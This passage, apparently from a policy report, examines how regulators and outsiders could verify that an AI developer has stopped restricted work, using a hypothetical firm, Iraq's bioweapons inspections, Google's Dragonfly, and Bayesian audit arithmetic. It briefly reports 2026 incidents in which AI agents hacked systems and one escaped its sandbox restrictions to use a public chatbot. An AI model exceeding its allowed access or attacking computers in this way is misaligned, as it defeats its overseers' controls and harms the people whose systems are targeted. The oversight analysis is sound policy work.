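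Scher is unsure how easy verification would be. Some checks, such as interviews and signed attestations, could start soon, but most checks on chip use need considerable development. The hardest problem is detecting a secret data centre. A covert project currently needs both chips and scarce experts, so inspectors can look for either. Once AI systems can do most of the research, it will need only the chips. A ban might still achieve a lot without perfect detection, because most people and investors avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on banned frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative.

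### Resident inspectors and challenge inspections

One of these proposals is to station full-time auditors inside AI companies. The precedent is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which since 1978 has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear plant to watch daily operations. The Chemical Weapons Convention instead lets any member state request a short-notice "challenge inspection" of any facility in another. The inspected state has no right to refuse, but no state has ever requested such an inspection.

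A resident inspector is well placed to notice relabelling. After a year with a team, an inspector will recognise it when it moves offices and changes its name, even without a document matching old names to new ones. The inspector may also come to like the team and accept its explanations too easily, which is a good reason to rotate inspectors. AI companies are harder to inspect than nuclear plants, because an inspector can see that a reactor is running but can't tell by watching engineers whether the model they are working on is forbidden. A resident at an AI company would therefore need access to code, logs and meetings.

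Challenge inspections can cover sites that resident inspectors don't, including undeclared ones. Their weakness is that a government has to make an accusation to start one. If the inspectors find nothing, that government has embarrassed itself and perhaps revealed what its spies know. No member has requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997, so nobody knows how well one would work in practice. The lack of requests could mean that the threat deters cheating, or that members find the right too risky to use.

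At Larkfield, a resident could follow the 500 known projects, while a right to search at short notice would let the regulator check rented chips or a subsidiary that the company hadn't mentioned. The regulator should probably carry out some of these searches at random, so that a visit doesn't amount to an accusation.

### Checks that protect trade secrets

Companies resist inspections partly because inspectors might learn their secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention deals with this through "managed access". The inspected side may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and log off its computers, and inspectors may have to choose a limited number of buildings at random. Random choice would transfer well to AI, because a company wouldn't know which projects to prepare for a visit. Letting the company log off its computers would defeat the purpose of an AI inspection, since nearly all the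 evidence is on them.

AI inspectors therefore need ways to check digital records while seeing as little as possible. Scher proposes automated code review for this. Another method uses identifiers calculated from the contents of files, like those in Git. The company gives the identifiers to the regulator and keeps the files. Months later, the auditor can ask for a file and recalculate its identifier. If it matches the one the regulator holds, nobody has changed the file since.

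The regulator learns almost nothing about files it doesn't request, and the company can't secretly rewrite them. To have a 95% chance of catching a company that had altered 1% of its files, an auditor would need to check about 300, chosen at random. Scher mentions a similar idea, a signed ledger of an organisation's software code. Neither method would reveal that a description was false when it was written, or that the company had left out a project.

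A third approach is to let a trusted evaluator see everything and publish only conclusions. METR did roughly this at Anthropic. The evaluator can answer almost any question, including what a project is for, but everyone else has to trust the answers. A regulator could make them easier to trust by giving a second evaluator the same records and comparing the conclusions.

### How monitoring can be abused

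Some of the checks on Scher's list are intrusive, including monitoring software on researchers' work devices, secured workplaces without personal phones, polygraphs, sting operations and review of papers before publication. Scher warns that without adequate safeguards, governments could use such tools to carry out political repression, suppress legitimate research or spy on people more widely. Well-meaning officials could also apply a restriction so clumsily that lawful research stops. Information that inspectors collect can leak, and a central store of AI companies' code would be an obvious target for thieves.

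The objection is strong against checks that cover everyone in a field, most of whom have done nothing wrong. It is weaker against checks on a company that has signed a consent order after an investigation, although the employees never signed anything. Larkfield's auditor could reasonably read Tern's experiment log and the server records of who uploaded the 30 shared files. Reading the messages of all 2,500 technical employees in case one mentions the old project would be much harder to justify.

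A regulator can limit the damage by specifying in advance which records inspectors may read and for what purpose, and by logging every search so that a court can review it. It should also prohibit any other use of the records. This has a serious drawback, because inspectors looking for a forbidden project may find evidence of an unrelated offence and be unable to use it. But if staff believe that anything they write could be used in another case, they will write less down, and the next auditor will have fewer records to read.

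## What can be established without internal records

Most people who want to know whether Larkfield obeyed its order will never see its records. Journalists, campaigners, rival companies and foreign governments have to work from what the company publishes, buys, builds and sells. This evidence is sometimes enough to prove that a capability exists, or that a company has described its work falsely, but almost never that work has stopped.

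### Which questions outside sources can answer

| Outside source | Did the work continue? | Is it the same capability? | Is it unlawful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company filings | Only for large lines of business | No | They record what the company told investors |
| Public contracts | Often, if a government is paying | Sometimes, from the description | They show who paid, which matters for a funding ban |
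| Freedom of information requests | Sometimes, for public bodies | Sometimes | They may give dates and the legal basis |
| Supplier and customs records | They can reveal purchases that don't fit the stated purpose | Only for specialised goods | Only if a rule covers the purchase or its declaration |
| Satellite images and power data | Only for whole sites | No | Only for limits on a site's size or power use |
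| Published research | Yes, but late | Yes, for the method described | Rarely |
| Tests of released products | Rarely | Yes | Sometimes, if the restriction covers the product |

Filings are fairly reliable because a company can be liable for misleading its shareholders. Anthropic has had public shareholders since it joined the stock market on 19 November 2026, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. But published accounts combine the spending of many projects, so the $11 million that Larkfield spends on resilience testing would not be listed separately from its other research costs.

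Even for government work, contracts and freedom of information requests can fail to reveal a program's successors. Both were available for Total Information Awareness, but identifying one of its successors took leaked emails.

Baker and colleagues list satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six main layers of verification. Images are most useful for finding a large undeclared data centre, and much less useful for telling what a known one is doing. OpenAI has joined a data centre project in Ohio that will need about eight gigawatts. If each of Larkfield's 10,000 chips draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, the whole company would use 14 megawatts, less than 0.2% of the Ohio project's power. Tern's share would be about 84 kilowatts, which no outsider could pick out of Larkfield's electricity bill.

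Tests of released products are the best outside evidence of what a technology does, as the examination of Meta's glasses app showed. They can still understate what a developer has built, because the developer may have trained the public version to refuse requests that an internal version would carry out.

A restricted capability that acts on other people's computers may also leave traces there. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected an intrusion in July 2026, about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Such traces are often hard to attribute. In September, according to KTVU, the research lab Transluce reported that AI agents had tried to hack a Canadian government website. The tactics resembled those of earlier OpenAI agents, but Transluce did not confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. Similar traces found by a victim of Larkfield's Tern would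 show that somebody's AI could attack computers, but they probably would not show whose AI it was, and they certainly would not show which project had built it.

### Iraq's growth medium

The strongest case for outside records is the exposure of Iraq's biological weapons programme in 1995. After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council banned Iraq from having such weapons and required it to declare everything connected with them. Iraq told inspectors from the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) that it had only ever run a small military research programme, with ten staff, which ended in 1990.

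In autumn 1994 the inspectors tried to account for all the equipment and growth medium (nutrients for growing bacteria) that Iraq had acquired. They drew on inspections, talks with Iraqi officials and information from cooperating governments, according to *UNSCOM and the Iraqi Biological Weapons Program*, the Federation of American Scientists' digest of the inspectors' reports.

An April 1995 report gives the inspectors' figures (United Nations, 1995). In 1988 an Iraqi import agency bought nearly 39,000 kilograms of growth medium, which Iraq said was for hospital laboratories. By Iraq's own account, its hospitals used less than 200 kilograms a year, so the purchase would have lasted about two centuries. The manufacturer guaranteed the medium for only four to five years, in which time the hospitals would have used at most 1,000 kilograms, less than 3% of the total.

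The details of the order didn't fit hospital use either. Growth medium spoils quickly once opened, so hospitals normally receive it in packs of a kilogram or less. Iraq's came in drums of 25 to 100 kilograms. The agency had bought only a few types, which suited the production of anthrax and botulinum toxin but did not include the ones hospitals used most. Iraq called the order a one-off mistake, but the inspectors learned of further purchases in 1989 and 1990.

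About 22 tonnes of the medium were still in storage in Iraq, which left 17 tonnes missing. Iraq said it had sent the missing medium to hospitals around the country, and that rioters had destroyed it after the war, along with the paperwork. Iraq first produced documents to support part of this story, then admitted it had "recreated" them.

Suppliers also contradicted Iraq on other points. One confirmed that Iraq had tried to order dangerous strains of anthrax. Another said Iraq had ordered an advanced air filtration system for the laboratories at Al Hakam, which Iraq described as an animal feed plant. Iraq denied both.

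When the inspectors confronted Iraq in February 1995, it continued to deny everything. According to the United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1995), Iraq admitted on 1 July that it had run an offensive programme and produced biological agents at Al Hakam, but it denied putting them into weapons. In August General Hussein Kamel, who had headed the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Ten days later Iraq admitted it had filled 166 bombs and 25 missile warheads with biological agents.

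The growth medium was probably not the only reason for the July admission. Iraq wanted the Security Council to lift sanctions, and in May it had offered to discuss biological weapons if the prospects of that improved.

The Iraqi case also gives only limited support for working purely from outside. Outsiders could have learned about the purchases from suppliers, but the figure for hospital use came from declarations that Iraq had to make, and the inspectors needed access to the stores to account for the 22 tonnes of medium. Between October 1994 and March 1995, their monitoring teams made 51 visits to 20 sites. They had 24 cameras, 16 of them at Al Hakam, and could examine site records and interview staff. A journalist with only the import figures could have estimated hospital demand from other countries' use, but would not have known how much medium was left.

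The mismatch was strong evidence that Iraq had lied about its past programme and about why it bought the 39 tonnes. Such a lie was itself a breach, because the Security Council required a truthful declaration. But the figures did not show whether Iraq had continued making biological weapons after 1991, because it had bought the 39 tonnes three years before the ban.

An equivalent of Iraq's growth medium would be hard to find at an AI company. Iraq had bought almost 200 times its yearly civilian need, so the inspectors could be quite wrong about hospital demand and still reach the right conclusion. Outsiders cannot estimate how many chips an AI developer's lawful projects need with enough confidence to call the rest suspicious. A specialised supplier, such as the contractor that builds practice networks for Tern, would be a better source of evidence.

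### What OpenAI and Anthropic said they had stopped

The voluntary pauses that OpenAI and Anthropic announced in 2026 show how much of a company's account outsiders can confirm.

The first OpenAI announcement followed the Hugging Face intrusion and early signs that a coming model, Astra, might be dangerously good at hacking. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) described a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the company's latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and many other jobs involving Astra remained on hold until the company had moved them to more secure systems. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued. In a newsletter, OpenAI added that this was "not a pause on all research, training, or customer-facing products".

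On 20 September, an OpenAI agent that was supposed to have no live internet access got through a gap in the company's controls and used a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would not resume training the model involved. It also paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. The pause would last until the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more security testing. OpenAI said it would resume only when it was "confident that we have additional safeguards", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models*.

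On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it would start pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next frontier model in January instead of November, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security projects. Chief executive Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that no incident had prompted the delay and that stopping or pausing AI development was "both infeasible and undesirable".

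| Announcement | What would stop | What would continue | What outsiders could confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Two weeks of reinforcement learning on models meant for release; the largest planned run; many Astra jobs | Smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and products | That the products were still available |
| OpenAI, September | One training run permanently; training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models until further tests | By implication, work on less capable models | Whether a planned model came out |
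| Anthropic, November | The start of pretraining for one model, until at least January | Smaller research and AI development generally | Perhaps some staff moves, from public profiles |

The second column matters most to a regulator, and outsiders could confirm almost none of it. OpenAI would not say when its August slowdown had begun or when work would return to normal, according to The Insider's *OpenAI объявила о замедлении разработки ИИ после сбоя в контроле над агентами*, which cites The Guardian. Even someone with a complete record of OpenAI's electricity use would therefore not have known which weeks to compare. Total power use might also have hardly changed, because the chips could have switched to other work.

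The September wording was also ambiguous. "With tool-use" might apply to training, evaluation and inference, or to inference alone. If it applied to all three, OpenAI could go on training its most capable models as long as they didn't use tools. If it applied only to inference, all training of those models had to stop. The company's staff presumably knew which was meant, but even an outsider who detected a training run could not have been sure whether it broke the promise. The phrase "most capable models" also doesn't specify which models are covered.

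Outsiders can check a model's release much more easily than its internal development. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelves New Model Due to Safety Worries* (2026) reports that in late September OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Anyone could see whether that model went on sale, but a company can keep a model off the market and still train it further, use it internally or build its successor.

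Anthropic's delay is harder still to check, because there was no existing run to stop. If its next model comes out in the summer, outsiders won't be able to work out when pretraining began, since they don't know how long the training took. The staff moves might be visible on professional networking sites, but they could also mislead an investigator. Many of the people Anthropic had already moved came from reinforcement learning and pretraining, so the move to safety work that Anthropic described would look the same as relabelling.

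Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, but revealed this only around the start of September (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*). If the public can miss a real pause at a leading AI company, it could presumably also miss training that continued during an announced pause.

None of this suggests that either company lied. Both had published embarrassing incidents of their own, and the pauses slowed them down in a close race. These are reasons to trust the companies, but they don't verify the companies' claims. In WBOI's interview *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns*, Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that checking companies' disclosures would take independent auditors with access to internal documents.

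### What outsiders are likely to miss

Small experiments are the most obvious gap in what outsiders can detect. About half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue needed no more than eight chips, too few to show up in satellite images or electricity suppliers' records.

Unreleased models are a second gap, which grows if companies release less of what they build. Outsiders can test a product on the day it comes out, but the developer may have had the capability for months by then. If the company uses the model only internally, there may never be a product to test. Anthropic's new high-security computing clusters are a sensible precaution against hackers stealing its most sensitive models, but as a side effect, fewer employees may be able to see the work and report it.

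Outsiders also struggle to interpret facilities that can do both permitted and forbidden work. In late 1990 Iraq took over a foot-and-mouth disease vaccine plant at Daura for its weapons programme, and used six of its vaccine fermenters to make about 5,400 litres of concentrated botulinum toxin. From the air, it would still have looked like a vaccine plant. UNSCOM had to monitor 79 biological sites, including 13 breweries, distilleries and dairies, most of which presumably made only drinks and dairy products. A data centre that trains a forbidden model one day and answers customers' questions the next is no easier to interpret.

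Purchase records may not show who uses the equipment when a developer works through affiliates. Iraq moved nine large fermenters to Al Hakam from its own veterinary laboratories in 1988, so no foreign supplier had a record of where they ended up. For another fermenter, it gave the seller a false certificate naming a different site and organisation. At an AI company, the affiliate might be a subsidiary, a university partner or a joint venture with its own accounts.

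Getting supplier records also depends on the suppliers' governments. In 1999, eight years after the ban, United Nations inspectors were still waiting for several governments to answer questions about what Iraq had bought.

### "No evidence found" and evidence of stopping

An investigator who finds nothing may have searched where the work would never have been visible. If outside methods would detect a continuing project like Tern one time in ten, an investigator would usually find no evidence even though the work was going on. "No evidence found" is therefore nearly meaningless unless the report also states what the investigator searched and what that search could have detected.

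Even inspectors with good access can be wrongly reassured. In June 1995 UNSCOM's chairman told the Security Council that the inspectors had achieved most of what the Council required on Iraq's chemical weapons, although some uncertainties remained. By then they had inspected dozens of chemical sites. In August they obtained a large collection of Iraqi documents and concluded that Iraq had produced the nerve agent VX on an industrial scale, although it had declared only laboratory work. The documents also showed at least $100 million in undeclared purchases for Iraq's main chemical weapons site.

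Evidence that the work stopped is anything that would be unlikely to exist if the work had continued. A supplier might confirm that the company cancelled a specialised contract and returned the equipment, or a witness might watch the company delete a model and its copies. Each covers only part of the work, but is still better evidence than hearing nothing about it.

If nobody witnesses the end of a programme, it can be hard to verify later, as it was in Iraq. Iraq said it had destroyed its biological weapons in 1991, on an oral order whose date nobody could remember. It showed inspectors a place where it said it had destroyed the warheads, then changed its story. It had also declared the destruction of 89 missiles when it had destroyed only 83, to hide that it had been making its own engines. After that, the inspectors had little reason to accept its other figures without proof. In 1998 a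 team of experts could not verify any part of Iraq's biological accounts, including the growth medium, according to UNSCOM's *Report of the Executive Chairman on the Activities of the Special Commission*.

Those gaps did not prove that the programme had survived, though FAS thought in 1998 that parts of it probably had. After the 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group (2004) searched Iraq for banned weapons. It found that Iraq had decided in the 1990s to make its own growth medium, and suspected that Iraq meant to resume the weapons programme one day. But it had no direct evidence that anyone had used this medium to produce anthrax after 1991. An organisation that has stopped such work may be unable to prove it if it has lied about its past and lost its records.

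External investigators can state their findings firmly, for example that a released product has a capability, that a company bought something it denied buying, or that its explanation doesn't fit the quantities involved. They can sometimes conclude that a product breaches a restriction, if the restriction's wording is clear and the test reproduces the forbidden function. They should almost never conclude that restricted work has stopped throughout an organisation.

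Suppose an outside group tests every model that Larkfield releases in the year after the order, and none enters more than eight of the 50 test systems. The contractor confirms that it still builds practice networks for Larkfield but won't say for which project. The group can report that it found no sign of the forbidden capability in the released models, and that Larkfield still buys a service used by the team it closed. It should add that it had no access to unreleased models, research logs or subsidiaries. It cannot conclude that Larkfield has complied, or that the contractor's work is part of a breach, since Larkfield may lawfully test its own software.

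UNSCOM's April 1995 report is a good model for wording a suspicion. The inspectors already believed that Iraq had run a weapons programme, a conclusion that a later account, quoted by FAS, called "unequivocal". But in the report, they told the Security Council that Iraq had failed to account for the materials, and that there was a "high risk" it had bought them, and used some of them, for forbidden purposes. They also warned that they couldn't be sure they were monitoring every relevant site.

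## Weighing the evidence and deciding when it is enough

A phrase like UNSCOM's "high risk" doesn't tell a government how probable a breach is. An auditor can be more exact by using Bayes' rule, a formula for revising a probability as evidence comes in:

odds after the evidence = odds before it × likelihood ratio₁ × likelihood ratio₂ × …

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 5% means odds of 1 to 19. The starting odds come from the base rate, or how common relabelling is among comparable projects. The likelihood ratio for a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if restricted work continues than if it has stopped.

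### Three signals about Tern

Suppose Larkfield's auditor has seen staff lists, accounts and computing totals but hasn't yet opened any code. The base rate is 5%. The auditor judges that Tern's overlap with the closed team is three times as probable if the forbidden work continues, its new cost centre four times, and its heavy use of computing twice. If the three signals are independent, the odds become

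1/19 × 3 × 4 × 2 = 24/19 ≈ 1.26

which is a probability of about 56%.

But the first two signals aren't independent. When engineers move to a new project, their salaries move to its cost centre, so a single lawful decision to start a security project would produce both. The auditor should therefore ask how much the spending adds once the staff moves are known:

combined ratio = ratio for staff × ratio for spending, given the staff moves

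If the spending is then only a third more likely if the work continued than if it did not, the combined ratio is 3 × 4/3 = 4 instead of 12. The odds fall to 8/19 and the probability to about 30%.

*Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014), a paper on combining opinions from different sources, calls this mistake double counting. It happens whenever two opinions rest partly on the same evidence. An auditor who hears the same rumour about Tern from a journalist and a former employee may have only one source, because both could have heard it from the same engineer.

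Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US intelligence agencies relied on an informant code-named Curveball, whose claims about biological weapons were false. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Intelligence Analysts Whiffed on a ‘Curveball’*, an analyst told investigators that these claims had also "pushed" chemical weapons experts towards bolder judgements, although Curveball claimed no inside knowledge of chemical weapons. Anyone who then treated the biological and chemical weapons assessments as supporting each other was partly counting the same false claims twice.

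*A defense of Columbo* (2010), an introduction to probability in forensic work, notes that ten independent pieces of evidence with a ratio of 10 each are mathematically as strong as one with a ratio of ten billion. Investigators of relabelling will rarely have ten independent pieces, because people, money, code and computing tend to move together, so they will usually do better to look for one strong record. Suppose the auditor now finds the experiment log in which Tern's first training run loads the forbidden model, and judges this 20 times as probable if the work continues, even allowing for the staff moves. The probability rises from 30% to about 89%.

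The results depend heavily on numbers that the auditor has to estimate. With a base rate of 1%, the three signals would give a probability of 20% even if they were independent, and with a base rate of 20% they would give 86%. There are no good figures for how often AI developers relabel forbidden work, so an auditor should report a range.

*Inference Networks and the Evaluation of Evidence* (2013) points out that small errors in a likelihood can also matter a lot. If a signal appears in 90% of continuing projects and 1% of lawful ones, its likelihood ratio is 90. If it actually appears in 3% of lawful projects, the ratio is 30. Changing the 90% to 80% would barely matter. Auditors should therefore spend more effort finding out how often lawful projects look suspicious, which they can do by examining projects they already know are lawful.

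### How many projects to review

Tern already looked suspicious, but an auditor may also want to check projects that don't. If 10 of Larkfield's 500 projects are relabelled and the auditor reviews 50 at random, the chance that the sample includes at least one of the ten is

1 − (490/500 × 489/499 × … × 441/451) ≈ 65%

If only one project is relabelled, the review has a 10% chance of catching it. A review that finds nothing is therefore modest evidence that there aren't ten relabelled projects, and almost no evidence that there isn't one. If the auditor recognises only 80% of the relabelled projects they review, the chance of catching at least one of ten falls to about 57%.

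Nuclear inspectors work backwards from the chance of detection they want. The IAEA uses the formula

n = N × (1 − β^(1/D))

where n is the number of items to check, N is the total, D is the number of false items the inspectors want to be able to detect, and β is the chance they will accept of missing all of them. Its usual low, medium and high settings are detection chances of 20%, 50% and 90%. The table applies them to Larkfield, assuming the auditor recognises every relabelled project in the sample.

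| Chance of detection | Reviews needed if 10 projects are relabelled | Reviews needed if 1 is relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 12 | 100 |
| 50% | 34 | 250 |
| 90% | 103 | 450 |

Repeating the audit helps, but choosing projects well can help more. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the chance of catching a particular problem over c audits as

1 − (1 − dm/n)ᶜ

where the auditor inspects m of n items each time and recognises a problem with probability d. In its example, an auditor who inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls with d at 0.8 has a 32% chance of catching a given fault in one audit and about 69% over three. For a single relabelled project at Larkfield, with 50 reviews out of 500, the figures are 8% and 22%. If the staff and financial records first narrowed the search to 100 projects, including the relabelled one, they would rise to 40% and 78%.

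An automated screen could check all 500 projects but, like text matching, it would raise false alarms. Suppose ten projects are relabelled, and the screen catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of lawful projects. It would flag about eight relabelled projects and 24 or 25 lawful ones, so only about a quarter of the flagged projects would be relabelled. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. A flag has a likelihood ratio of 80/5, or 16, which raises the probability that a project is relabelled from 2% to about 25%.

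The IAEA generally sets its false alarm rate at around 1% to limit the number of discrepancies its inspectors have to investigate. At Larkfield, a 1% rate would mean about five false alarms instead of 24 or 25, but a stricter screen would usually miss more of the relabelled projects.

The chance of a false alarm also grows with each additional audit. *A Benchmark for Strategic Auditee Gaming Under Continuous Compliance Monitoring* (2026) simulated an honest company whose reports contained random errors. With four audits, each with a 5% false alarm rate, 16.5% to 19.5% of simulations produced at least one false alarm. Dividing the 5% among the four audits, a standard adjustment called the Bonferroni correction, reduced this to at most 6.5%.

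If Larkfield's auditor ran the screen every quarter without such a correction, it could wrongly flag about 90 of the 490 lawful projects within a year, assuming each quarter's errors are independent. If the same harmless feature triggered the screen in a project every quarter, the total would stay closer to 25, but repeat flags on that project would add no evidence of relabelling beyond the first.

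### Google's Dragonfly

Google said it had shelved Dragonfly, its censored search engine for China. No law had banned the project, so continuing it would at most have broken an assurance. The case is still useful because Google employees collected two of the signals an auditor would look for, and neither was easy to interpret.

The news site The Intercept revealed the project in August 2018. According to a leaked transcript, Google's search chief, Ben Gomes, had discussed a launch date between January and April 2019. In December 2018, chief executive Sundar Pichai told Congress that Google had no plan to launch a search engine in China "right now". The Intercept (2018) pointed out that this could be true only if Google had slowed or stopped the project since August.

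There was good evidence that work on Dragonfly, Google's censored search project for China, had ended. Its engineers had been using searches on 265.com, a Chinese web directory owned by Google, to work out which results the censors would block. Google's privacy staff learned of this from the press and objected, and the engineers lost access to the data, according to The Intercept's *Google’s Secret China Project “Effectively Ended” After Internal Confrontation*. They then had to use searches by Chinese speakers in countries such as the United States and Malaysia, which were much less useful. Several groups of engineers moved to work on India, Indonesia, Russia, the Middle East and Brazil.

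In mid-December Caesar Sengupta, an executive who helped lead Dragonfly, told its staff that Google had no plans to launch it. He added that managers had started to "align cost centers to better reflect what people are actually working on". People who knew the project said staff were to finish their current jobs before moving to other teams.

Some employees outside the project didn't trust these assurances and began watching the code for Dragonfly's two phone apps. The Intercept reported in March 2019 that they had counted about 500 changes in December 2018 and more than 400 between January and February 2019. Since August 2017, the number had varied between about 150 and 500 a month. The employees also said that about 100 workers were still in Dragonfly's cost centre.

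The December figure was at the top of the normal range. A team still hoping to launch would have been busy, as would a team hurrying to finish before its members left. If the 400 changes are the total for January and February, the pace fell to around 200 a month, less than half of December's. That decline fits winding down slightly better, although ordinary development had sometimes been as slow. The code changes are therefore strong evidence that work didn't stop completely in December, but almost no evidence about whether anyone still meant to launch the product.

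The cost centre is better evidence of continued development, but it is still weak. Sengupta had written that the reallocation was just beginning, so some staff would have remained there for a while even if development was ending. Without an earlier count, outsiders also can't tell whether the 100 staff were most of the original team or the remainder of a much larger one.

A rough calculation can start with even odds between continued development and winding down. If the code changes have a likelihood ratio of 1, the cost centre 2, and the lost data and staff moves together 1/3, the odds become 2/3, a probability of 40% that development was continuing. Another reader could reasonably choose ratios that gave 25% or 60%. Either figure would have justified asking Google more questions, but not announcing that the project was continuing.

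In a statement to The Verge quoted in Futurism's *Censorship Lives*, Google called the employees' suspicion "wholly inaccurate" and said "there's no work happening on Dragonfly". The Independent's *Google employees suspect it is still working on secret Chinese 'Dragonfly' project* reports that Google denied any work since December. That denial goes further than saying that staff were finishing up, and it is hard to reconcile with 400 code changes. Google may have been denying only work towards a launch. The employees may also have counted changes made for other products, since Sengupta mentioned in his message that some staff had moved to "adjacent areas" such as Chinese-language features for users worldwide.

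Later that March, The Intercept reported that senior managers were assessing past work on Dragonfly in closed committees instead of using the usual review by colleagues. That added to employees' distrust, but a company still has to assess its staff's work on a cancelled project, and managers had an obvious reason to avoid another leak.

On 16 July 2019 Senator Josh Hawley asked Karan Bhatia, Google's vice president for government affairs, whether the company had abandoned Dragonfly. Bhatia answered, "Yes, we have terminated that" (transcript in Senator Josh Hawley's office, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). His answer deserves more weight than a press statement because lying to Congress can be a crime. It was the first public use of the word "terminated", though Google said the answer didn't reflect a new development (BuzzFeed News, 2019). Asked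 about the future, a spokesperson said only that Google had no plans to launch search in China. The company traced the announcement to its March statement (Harding, *Google Has ‘Terminated’ Project Dragonfly, Its Censored Chinese Search Engine*, 2019).

Dragonfly most likely wound down over the winter and had ended by July. Outsiders still can't say exactly when it ended or rule out that some of the work continued in other products. Colin McMillen, an engineer who had resigned from Google in February, predicted that the company would try again in a year or two "with a different code name or approach".

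An auditor could have learned much more by reading the code changes than by counting them. New features would suggest development, while deletions and notes for a future team would suggest winding down. The auditor could also have checked how quickly code changes and staff numbers fell after Google cancelled other projects.

### How much proof each step requires

Regulators need much less evidence to ask questions than to punish. The leading US case began when the FTC ordered salt producers to stop certain pricing practices. The companies filed compliance reports, which the FTC accepted. About four years later, it demanded far more detailed reports. Two companies refused, arguing that the agency was on a "fishing expedition".

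In *United States v. Morton Salt Co.* (1950), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the FTC's demand for extra reports, even though the agency had at most "a suspicion, or let us say a curiosity" about whether the companies' reforms had lasted. An agency can investigate just because it wants assurance that nobody is breaking the law, but its demand must fall within its authority, be reasonably definite and seek relevant information. If the FTC had instead asked a court to order the reports, the court could have required some evidence of a probable violation.

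Scher suggests a stricter procedure for searches under an international AI agreement, in which an international judge appointed with the host country's consent might have to approve each warrant. That would protect a country from politically motivated searches, but inspectors would need some evidence before they could look for more.

The table compares the usual US standards with the three early signals about Tern, before the auditor found the experiment log.

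| Step | What the regulator needs | Are the three signals enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Open an inquiry | A suspicion, or a wish to confirm compliance | Yes |
| Demand records | A relevant and reasonably specific demand within its powers | Yes |
| Win a civil penalty | Proof that a breach is more likely than not | No |
| Have a court find the company in contempt | Clear and convincing evidence | No |
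| Convict someone of a crime, such as destroying evidence | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | No |

If the signals were independent, the probability that the old work continued would be 56%. That does not by itself meet the more-likely-than-not standard for a civil penalty, because a breach also requires that the continued work is the same capability and that the order forbids it. Suppose the auditor later becomes 90% sure that the old work continued, 90% sure that any continued work is the same capability, and 70% sure that the order forbids it if so. The probability of a breach is then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.7, or about 57%, even though the auditor is fairly confident at every stage.

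The base rate also shouldn't count for much in deciding a penalty. It is a sensible guide to where an auditor should look, but it describes how other projects turned out, and fining Larkfield because other companies had cheated would be unfair. A penalty should rest on evidence about Tern itself, such as its experiment log, its code and what its model does in tests. An unexplained capability gain would justify demanding those records, but wouldn't replace them.

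### The cost of each kind of error

A regulator can make the trade-off explicit by estimating what each mistake would cost. If W is the cost of taking a step against a lawful project, and M is the cost of failing to take it against a forbidden one, the step is worthwhile when the probability of forbidden work is above

W ÷ (W + M)

Answering a request for a project's experiment log would take Larkfield's engineers perhaps a few hours. If failing to ask about a forbidden project would be 20 times as bad as asking about a lawful one, the threshold for asking is 1/21, or about 5%, and every project flagged by the screen in the earlier example is worth a request. Ordering Larkfield to delete a model requires stronger evidence, because the company may not be able to recover it. If wrongly deleting a lawful model would be nine times as bad as leaving a forbidden one in place for now, the threshold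 is 90%.

At Larkfield, a false positive could stop a team from repairing flaws before criminals exploit them. Engineers might leave, and other companies might avoid hiring people from teams that were shut down or describe their own projects less openly. A false negative leaves the company with a model that can break into computers by itself, which someone might steal or misuse. A false negative also puts competitors who obeyed similar orders at a disadvantage and makes the next company less likely to obey.

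These costs fall on different people, which can distort a regulator's choices. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) models a firm that screens applicants, some of whom cheat, using audits that sometimes flag honest people. More auditing makes the firm's decisions more accurate until it deters the cheats. Auditing beyond that point only flags more honest applicants, and eventually qualified people stop applying. A firm that doesn't bear the harm of false accusations prefers severe penalties and few audits, while a planner who counts that harm audits more and punishes less. The model gives some support to checking Larkfield often and keeping penalties moderate, though it isn't about AI regulation.

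Iraq is the obvious example of a false positive. Its government had hidden a biological weapons programme before 1995, so there was good reason to be suspicious in 2003. But the US WMD Commission's *Report to the President of the United States* (2005) concluded that the intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about Iraq's weapons. One cause was that they hadn't made clear how much of their analysis rested on assumptions. An auditor who suspects Larkfield because of its past should include that in the starting odds and not count it again when interpreting each new record.

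### The developer's reply

A developer should have the chance to answer before a regulator publishes a finding or imposes a penalty, because the developer often knows of innocent explanations that an auditor would miss. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission must send its preliminary findings to the developer of a general-purpose model and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine. The regulator should secure copies of the relevant records before revealing what it suspects. It should then show the developer the evidence, including the crosswalk and any test results, but withhold details that would identify a whistleblower.

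The weight of the developer's reply as evidence depends on how much of it the auditor can check. A flat denial has a likelihood ratio close to 1, since guilty and innocent companies are about equally likely to issue one. Google could have answered its employees much more convincingly by listing the January and February code changes and saying who made each one and why.

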